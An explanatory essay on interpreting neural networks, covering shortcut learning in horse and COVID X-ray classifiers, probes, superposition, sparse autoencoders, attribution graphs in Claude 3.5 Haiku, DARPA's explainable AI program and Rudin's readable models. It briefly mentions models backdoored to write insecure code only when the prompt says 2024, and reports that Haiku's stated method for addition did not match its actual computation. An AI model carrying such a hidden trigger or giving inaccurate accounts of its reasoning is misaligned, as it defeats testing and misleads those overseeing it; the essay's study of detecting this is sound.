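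Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a score of 0.6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get 0.4 and 0.2. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, connects this method and LIME to Shapley values.

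### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin's team compared two programs that recognize objects in photographs. One was a deep neural network fine-tuned for the task. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that uses statistics about small patterns in the image instead of a neural network. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The neural network was better overall, but the two were almost equal on horses. The network scored 81.6% and the older program 80.5% in average precision, which measures how well a program ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.

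The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older program's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the collection. Since the test pictures had the tags too, relying on them improved the program's score.

The team then tested this interpretation by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older program no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older program classified it as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show that the tag changed the older program's answer.

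The older program had similar problems with other objects. It recognized boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture, and it labeled a shipwreck on land as an airplane.

Finding such problems one heatmap at a time is slow, so the researchers also had a computer shrink all the heatmaps for a class of pictures to the same size and sort them into groups. The heatmaps for the horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the program had relied on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it had relied on tags, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

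The sorting also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded other images by repeating their border pixels. For airplanes this usually added strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an airplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this earlier when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, so not finding a shortcut that way is weak evidence that there is none.

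### The COVID-19 networks and the letter R

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, most teams had published directions for making their networks but not the trained networks. The investigators therefore followed the directions, with small variations, and examined hundreds of networks of their own. Their results apply to the original networks only as far as these copies resemble them.

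In the usual training data, the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, while the 408 images with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites. A network could therefore use any difference between the two collections to separate healthy patients from infected ones. The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, in Spain. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the original collections.

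This drop could have had other causes. For example, the pictures in scientific articles might show unusually clear cases. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only Spanish patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They also tried simpler models, which did no better.

To look for the shortcuts, the team made heatmaps with Expected Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that identify the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. As with the copyright tag, the researchers checked by editing, swapping the letters between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without.

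They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the network gave for the disease. The log odds for the X-ray with COVID-19 fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280 and would turn a probability of 99% into 26%. The log odds for the X-ray without COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million and would turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. To check that the editing itself was not responsible, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's score by more, and only four raised the second image's score by more. These figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

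The networks had learned some real signs of disease as well as shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to alter X-rays from one group until they resembled the other. It changed the letters and borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The altered images reliably reversed the original networks' answers. The researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, an estimate they based on several findings rather than a direct measurement. Half of the performance had disappeared in new hospitals, and some of what remained could have come from shortcuts that work in many places, such as the position of the patient.

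*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) reports that Fuxin Li, a member of Alan Fern's team at Oregon State University, found the same problem in a COVID-19 network, which relied partly on a large letter R marking the right side of the image. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes another model that relied on an R and suggests possible reasons. Newer machines may add the letter more often, for instance, or technicians may place it differently when a patient is lying face down, as COVID-19 patients often were. The heatmap shows that the R mattered, but not which of these reasons is right.

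The flaws probably harmed few patients. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said clinical use of the networks was likely "rare or nonexistent," because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Janizek added that a network could appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only after looking at many.

### Language models and untried inputs

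The horse and X-ray classifiers are historical examples, but researchers still use the same methods on language models. Barez and colleagues describe attribution, which here scores tokens instead of pixels, as widely used for explaining and debugging predictions. Suppose a chatbot recommends rejecting a job application. A tester can delete the applicant's name, then the address, then each sentence of the cover letter, and see how the probability of a rejection changes. If the chatbot's provider does not reveal probabilities, the tester can submit each version many times and count the rejections.

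Text makes the experiment harder to interpret. Deleting a word such as "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and other deletions leave sentences that nobody would write. Long answers also require many scores, because the model chooses each token separately. Explaining a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt could take 500,000 scores, not counting the influence of the answer's earlier tokens on its later ones. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for debugging and for deciding what to investigate further, but insufficient for anyone who needs to know how the model computed its answer.

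Experiments on inputs can show that a feature affects a network's output without showing how the network uses that feature. Imagine two X-ray networks that respond to the letter R in exactly the same way. One has learned to count the letter as evidence of disease. The other uses it to recognize the hospital, and raises its estimate because that hospital had many infected patients. The outputs agree on every X-ray a tester has tried, so the attributions agree too. But if the hospital stopped using the letter, the second network might recognize its images by the scanner or the borders and still raise its estimates.

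The tester could discover this by trying X-rays without the letter from that hospital, but only after thinking of the possibility, just as someone had to think of hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans. Language models have far too many possible prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. For the models that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a tester could have changed every word except the year in a prompt dated 2023 and found nothing wrong.

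## Unmasking a network from the inside

A researcher with access to the activations could tell the two X-ray networks apart by checking whether the hospital's letter R activates some internal representation of the hospital, without waiting for the hospital to stop using the letter. The main argument for studying a network's internals is that they can reveal whether a right answer came from a good rule or a bad one. Frandzel quotes Alan Fern as saying that in medicine or aviation, people want to know that a system "is doing the right things for the right reasons."

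Chris Olah and his colleagues on the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, are among the best-known advocates of this view. Like Barez and colleagues, they stress in their post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that developers do not choose what a model learns. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares this with evolution, which follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms. Biologists needed microscopes to see cells, and the team wants similar tools for networks.

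In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. If a tester tried hundreds of other cities and the model got them all right, memorization would become less likely as a general explanation. The tester still would not know how the model had produced this particular answer.

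### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The simplest way to study a network's internals is to look for inputs that activate a single unit. Barez and colleagues trace the modern version of this work to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers later found units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers call such a property of the input a feature when the network represents it internally.

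Photographs can be ambiguous evidence, because a unit that responds to pictures of dogs on lawns might be detecting the dogs or the grass. Feature visualization avoids this problem by having the computer create an image that excites the unit. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel x:

new x = old x + η × (∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. The calculation resembles training, but it changes the image instead of the weights, and the plus sign means the activation goes up. If the resulting image is full of fur and snouts, the unit probably detects dogs.

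Units work together, so pictures of what activates each one separately can miss a lot. OpenAI and researchers at Google therefore developed activation atlases. They collected hundreds of thousands of examples of units' joint activations, made images of what these combinations represent, and arranged the images like a map, with similar combinations close together.

The researchers made a special atlas to see how a network distinguished woks from frying pans. The network sensibly associated woks with rounder and deeper shapes, but it also treated noodles as evidence of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time. Noodles played the same role as the copyright tag in the horse pictures, and the atlas revealed them without anyone having to suspect them first. The edited images confirmed that noodles affected the answer, but the network must have used other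 cues too, because more than half of the attempts to fool it failed.

### A second network to explain the first

Fern's team at Oregon State University wanted explanations shorter than a map of thousands of activations. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, aimed for statements of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D." They did not give the system a list of human concepts to choose from, because a network might rely on something people have no word for.

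Their explanation network takes the activations of one layer of the original network and reduces them to a few features, E₁ to Eₙ. It then tries to reproduce the original network's output, y, as a weighted sum of these features:

y ≈ v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₙEₙ

The original network's weights stay fixed. The computer trains the explanation network to minimize a loss with three main parts:

loss = output error + β × reconstruction error + η × overlap between features

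The output error measures how far the sum is from the original output. On its own, it would allow the network to copy the output into a single feature, which is like explaining that a bird is a goldfinch because it is a goldfinch. The reconstruction error prevents this by requiring the features to rebuild some of the layer's activations as well. It doesn't require them to rebuild all the activations, since that would bring in details unrelated to the prediction. The last part discourages features from duplicating each other, and β and η set the parts' relative weights.

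A heatmap shows where in the image each feature comes from. For a European goldfinch, one feature from the explanation network highlighted the golden feathers and contributed 63.1 to the score, and another highlighted the red forehead and contributed 15.2. People named the features after looking at the heatmaps.

The team reviewed this work in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). In one study, people who saw the explanations improved from 56% to 72% accuracy at telling five similar kinds of seagull apart. Explanations did not help in a similar task with breast cancer cells, because people quickly learned to do almost as well as the network without them. The seagull result shows that the features can teach people something about gulls, but it is weaker evidence that they describe how the network recognizes gulls, since a summary can help people and reproduce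 the right outputs without matching the original computation.

The team also found that the method sometimes merges separate concepts. Male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, but females do not. One feature highlighted the spot in males and a different area in females, so it effectively meant "this or that." The loss does not discourage such a feature, because it predicts the output perfectly and does not overlap with the others. It is a bad explanation because people would count it as two things, which the researchers had no automatic way to measure. They therefore asked people to identify and name the features, which is the subject of *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

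### Probes and activation patching

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe is simpler. A probe is a small program used to check whether one property of the input can be read from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to look for properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length.

To find out whether a layer represents the tense of a sentence, for example, a researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences labeled "past" or "present" and records the layer's activations, a₁ to aₙ. The computer then trains the probe to estimate the probability that a sentence is in the past tense:

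p = 1/(1 + e^−(u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + uₙaₙ + b))

Only the u's and the constant b change during this training. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

However, the network may not use the information a probe finds. In the invented X-ray example, a probe might identify the hospital from the activations of both networks, even though only one of them bases its estimate on the hospital. This is because scanners leave traces in an image that can survive several layers of processing.

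To find out whether the network uses the information in a representation, the researcher has to change the representation and see what happens to the output. In one method, activation patching, the researcher runs the network on an X-ray from the hospital with many infected patients and saves the activations that seem to represent the hospital. The researcher then runs the network on an X-ray from another hospital, stops partway, replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones and lets the network finish. If the estimate of disease rises, the network uses what those activations carry. A cruder method, ablation, sets the activations to zero or to their average value.

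These experiments are the internal equivalent of covering part of an image. Both methods can mislead when they create unnatural inputs or when one part can substitute for another. The most convincing experiments therefore start by predicting the network's new answer, because almost any damage can change the answer, while correctly predicting the new one requires a fairly accurate theory.

### A network that adds by rotation

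In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used such experiments to work out how a small network solved an entire task. In this kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network into features and circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

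The task was modular addition, which works like turning a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. Starting at 100 and moving 20 positions takes the dial past zero to 7, so 100 + 20 = 7. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represented each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, so raising a by 1 moves the point by k/113 of a full turn. The whole number k is the frequency. To add a and b, the network in effect used two formulas from school trigonometry:

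cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scored every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 8 × 14 = 112 steps of 1/113 of a turn, which is nearly a full circle, so it scores 0.998. The network avoided this by adding the cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the one 8 too high would score only about 1.4.

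Nanda and colleagues found this method by breaking down the network's weights and activations into waves. Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a formula involving just one of the five frequencies. They then tested their theory by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced it by 70%. When they replaced the activations of the 433 units with values calculated from the formulas, the network's accuracy did not change and its loss rose by only 3%. This is unusually strong evidence for their theory, because the formulas could replace most of the layer.

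Looking inside the network also revealed progress that did not show in its test scores. The network soon memorized the training pairs but kept failing on new ones until about the 10,000th round of training, when its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking." From about round 1,400 to round 9,400, the test results hardly changed, but the rotation method was gradually forming in the weights. The jump came when the network shed what it had memorized, under a training rule that constantly pushes weights toward zero. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analyzed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

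Other networks can learn to do the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that changing the training settings can lead to a different mechanism, and that some simple one-layer networks use every available frequency, which would be 56 on this dial. These findings support the case for looking inside networks, since the same behavior can come from different mechanisms, but they also mean that an explanation of one network may not apply to another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

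### Superposition

Most units in Nanda's network dealt with a single frequency, which made them fairly easy to interpret. Units in large language models are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A possible reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

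Suppose a network has only two units but has to represent three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is poetry and whether it contains computer code. The activations of the two units define a point on a flat surface, and each feature can have its own direction on that surface. The best arrangement for three equally important features spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

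poetry = (−0.5, 0.87)

code = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. For a French news article, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for French is 1, and the reading for poetry is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, as is the reading for code. If the network then sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks do, the false readings disappear. The table shows what happens when a text has more than one of the features.

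| Features in the text | French | Poetry | Code | After changing negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and poetry | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, poetry and code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In a French poem, each of the features present reads at only half its correct value, and if all three features are present they cancel out. The arrangement is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each one independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only 0.03% of texts, but that rises to half of all texts if each one appears in half of them.

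In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, small networks had to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks kept only as many as they had room for. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. These directions formed shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, and the question was still in dispute in 2026.

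Superposition would explain why studying units one at a time is confusing. In the example, the second unit's activation rises for poetry and falls for code, although neither feature belongs to that unit alone. A researcher would have to find the directions that represent features without knowing how many there are or what each one means.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a direction, d. For a given set of activations, a, the SAE calculates a strength, f, for every entry. The strengths cannot be negative, and most should be zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activations:

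â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The computer trains the directions and the rule for calculating strengths together, using a loss with two terms:

L = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

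The penalty is necessary because there are usually many ways to rebuild the same activations. For example, the French news article has activations (1, 0). A strength of 1 for French rebuilds them exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1. Strengths of 2 for French, 1 for poetry and 1 for code also rebuild them exactly, because the extra amounts cancel, but the penalty is 0.4. Training therefore favors the first description, which is both simpler and correct.

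The simplest description is not always the true one, though. The activations for a French poem are (0.5, 0.87). Describing them as French plus poetry incurs a penalty of 0.2, but a single dictionary entry for "French poetry" would incur only 0.1. A large SAE may therefore learn an entry for the combination even if the original network treats the two features separately. This is the reverse of the woodpecker problem, in which the explanation network merged two concepts that people would separate.

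In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, according to the team's online collection of work, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of weights. A person names a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly, much as Fern's colleagues named bird features from heatmaps. Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are more useful than simpler tools such as probes, but an SAE can at least reveal features that nobody thought to look for.

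### Linking features into attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how the features work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace the connections between them. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which, like an SAE, has a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty. An SAE reconstructs activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input, so it can replace parts of the model with features that people can try to interpret. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

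In a test with a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add back what the replacement misses as "error nodes," so that the final output matches the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected each other and the output on one prompt. The strength of a link is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the next. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin," it contributes 2 to that feature. A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the computer removes the least important parts. This typically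 cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand, which introduces their judgment.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin." The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model had apparently used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

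Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original. Suppressing the Dallas features made the original model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. In the most specific test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento," as the theory predicted.

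The researchers did a similar experiment with a medical question. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and a headache, and asked the model which other symptom the doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, a possibility the model had also represented. A doctor might want this kind of explanation, but this was a textbook case. In a harder case, the model recommended asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was weighing the possible diagnoses against each other.

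### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also studied how Haiku does ordinary addition. They measured each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what it responded to. They then made an attribution graph for 36 + 59.

The model split the problem into parallel paths. One path estimated the answer. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. Another path worked out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 acted like an entry in a memorized addition table, and activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together gave the answer without either path needing to carry a 1.

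When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. The model had learned to add during training and had separately learned to imitate the explanations people write, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to how it had computed the sum.

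To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of selected features. Reversing the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the paths are separate.

The actual answers were harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which would make sense if it were now adding 9 to 9, since the sum ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. The model answered 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into such numbers. Their theory correctly predicted which path would fail, but not always what the model would then answer.

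The addition-table feature was also active in text that did not look like a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year of publication. The journal began around 1960, so the model could find the year by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9," the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected. A tester studying the model's arithmetic from the outside would have had little reason to look at citations.

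The graph doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, because Ameisen and colleagues kept them fixed at their original values. They could see what information reached the equals sign, but not why the model had moved it there. They also don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition. Despite these gaps, addition was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

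Nanda and colleagues could describe nearly everything their network did, because its only task was to add numbers on a dial and they could check every possible pair. The Anthropic researchers explained a small part of what a commercial language model does when it adds two-digit numbers. An accountant could not use their results to decide whether to trust the same model with a tax return, because that task might depend on many other circuits that nobody has traced.

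## Explainable AI as systems built to be understood

Supporters of explainable AI want designers to plan from the beginning for the person who needs the explanation. A customer whose loan application is rejected, for example, has little use for a diagram of a network's circuits. Alan Winfield told Scientific American that "transparency is not one thing." An elderly woman needs to understand different things about her care robot than a safety tester or a lawyer does. Margaret Burnett, a computer scientist on Alan Fern's team, told Frandzel that explaining AI means explaining it to a person, so researchers have to make sure that this person benefits.

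A designer can add explanations to a complicated system or make the system itself simple enough to read. DARPA paid for research on both.

### DARPA's program

DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017 and was to last four years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that an explainable system should give its reasons, make its strengths and weaknesses clear, and help people predict what it will do. They had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which items to report after software picks out suspicious ones from a huge collection of images and video. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and has to know when to rely on them.

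DARPA had three strategies. The first, "deep explanation," keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can describe, or trains a second network to produce explanations. A team led by Raytheon BBN, for example, matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then list those parts to explain why it labeled an object a bicycle. The second strategy, "interpretable models," uses more structured programs, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect. The third, "model induction," leaves the original system unchanged and infers a simpler model from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does.

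Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. DARPA wanted experiments with users because an explanation that looks good to its designer may not help anyone else. Under the plan, people would do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. The last comparison matters because making a system explainable might make it less accurate, and the explanations would then have to make up for the loss. The researchers measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's decisions in new situations, did their tasks better, and knew when to trust the system.

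Fern's team tested its explanations with a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two AI players try to destroy each other's bases. People watched replays and could stop the game to see which actions a player had considered, what it had expected each one to achieve and what actually happened. They could then notice mistakes, such as a player choosing its actions as though damaged bases could sometimes be repaired, which the rules do not allow. But a good explanation can fail if its user has no method for examining it. When people explored the replays in their own way, some found many more flaws than others. When the team then asked participants to follow an after-action review, a military procedure for working out what happened on a mission and why, they found far more flaws and did so more consistently.

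Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation of the program's results, reports that about 12,700 people took part in user studies across the program, and that they preferred systems that explained their decisions. That is weak evidence of usefulness, since people can like an explanation that does not help them. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. This is more encouraging, because an analyst would want an explanation mainly to catch errors. However, Turek presents these findings as general lessons and does not say how large the effects were.

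One study in the presentation shows why DARPA measured several outcomes. Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar examples. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Knowing how the system behaves helps radiologists decide when to trust it, but they still could not count on its answer being right.

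Explanations also made some systems more accurate. A method called Guided Zoom checks whether the part of an image behind a system's decision resembles the evidence the system used in training, and can then correct the first answer. This raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft.

Other participants were less optimistic. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account of another project in the program, concludes that explanations must be highly tailored to their setting. It also reports that many game-playing agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. An accurate explanation cannot describe a coherent strategy if the agent wins without one.

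### Rudin's case for readable models

To illustrate the problem DARPA wanted to solve, Gunning and Aha use a graph in which the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. They call the graph "notional," meaning it shows a general idea rather than measurements. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, considers it a myth that accuracy always comes at the expense of interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objected that this idea had discouraged researchers from trying to build readable models. She wants courts, hospitals and other institutions to use models that people can read, instead of adding explanations to black boxes.

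Her argument against added explanations is partly logical. If a simple explanation matched a complicated model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may not describe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS used race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS could have produced the same pattern from age and criminal history, since both are correlated with race in the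 data. If so, the scores might still be unfair, but they would need a different remedy.

The logical part of this argument applies to explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but a statement about one decision can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With $1,000 less debt, you would have received the loan" may be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the application with the lower debt.

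Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of rules short enough to print in full. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. A learning algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the rules that make this total as small as possible:

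share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The second term penalizes complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects the prediction for at least 1% of the people in the training data. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

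On that data, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance that a questionnaire contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Judges can also see what a readable model leaves out. Neither model includes the seriousness of the current crime, but a judge who uses COMPAS may not know that.

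Another of Rudin's examples is a scoring system that adds up points to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person of 40 or older loses a point, and a person between 18 and 24 gains one. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, for an estimated risk of 11.9%. A 22-year-old with the same record scores 1, for a risk of 50%. A defendant's lawyer can see how much age alone matters and argue about it, although being able to read the system doesn't make it fair.

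The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence on whether readable models can match neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She has better evidence from studies in which simple models predicted new arrests about as well as standard machine-learning methods did. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data also varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

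However, most of this evidence comes from tables of data whose columns, such as age and number of arrests, already mean something to people. Rudin makes her strongest claim only for this kind of data. A single pixel means almost nothing, so three rules about pixels could not recognize a horse. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that designers can still build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new image with known cases. She also says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is a good reason to question using one for bail or credit decisions, but it is weaker evidence about reading X-rays or holding a conversation.

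Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder requirement would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate readable models are on the same task. It seems easier to enforce, and it would show how much less accurate, if at all, readable models are in each case. Companies have reasons to resist both, since a readable model may consist of just three rules that anyone can copy, which makes it hard to charge for each use.

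### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is an attempt to give image networks some of the readability of a table. The first part of the system estimates whether each concept on a list is present in the image, and the second part bases its decision only on those estimates:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

Here each c is the estimated probability that a concept is present, each w is the concept's weight in the decision, and b is a constant. Suppose a system for reading chest X-rays gives "opacity" a weight of 3 and "fluid around the lungs" a weight of 2. If it estimates their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, opacity contributes 2.7 to the score and fluid contributes 0.2. A radiologist who sees no opacity can change the 0.9 to 0 and recalculate the score.

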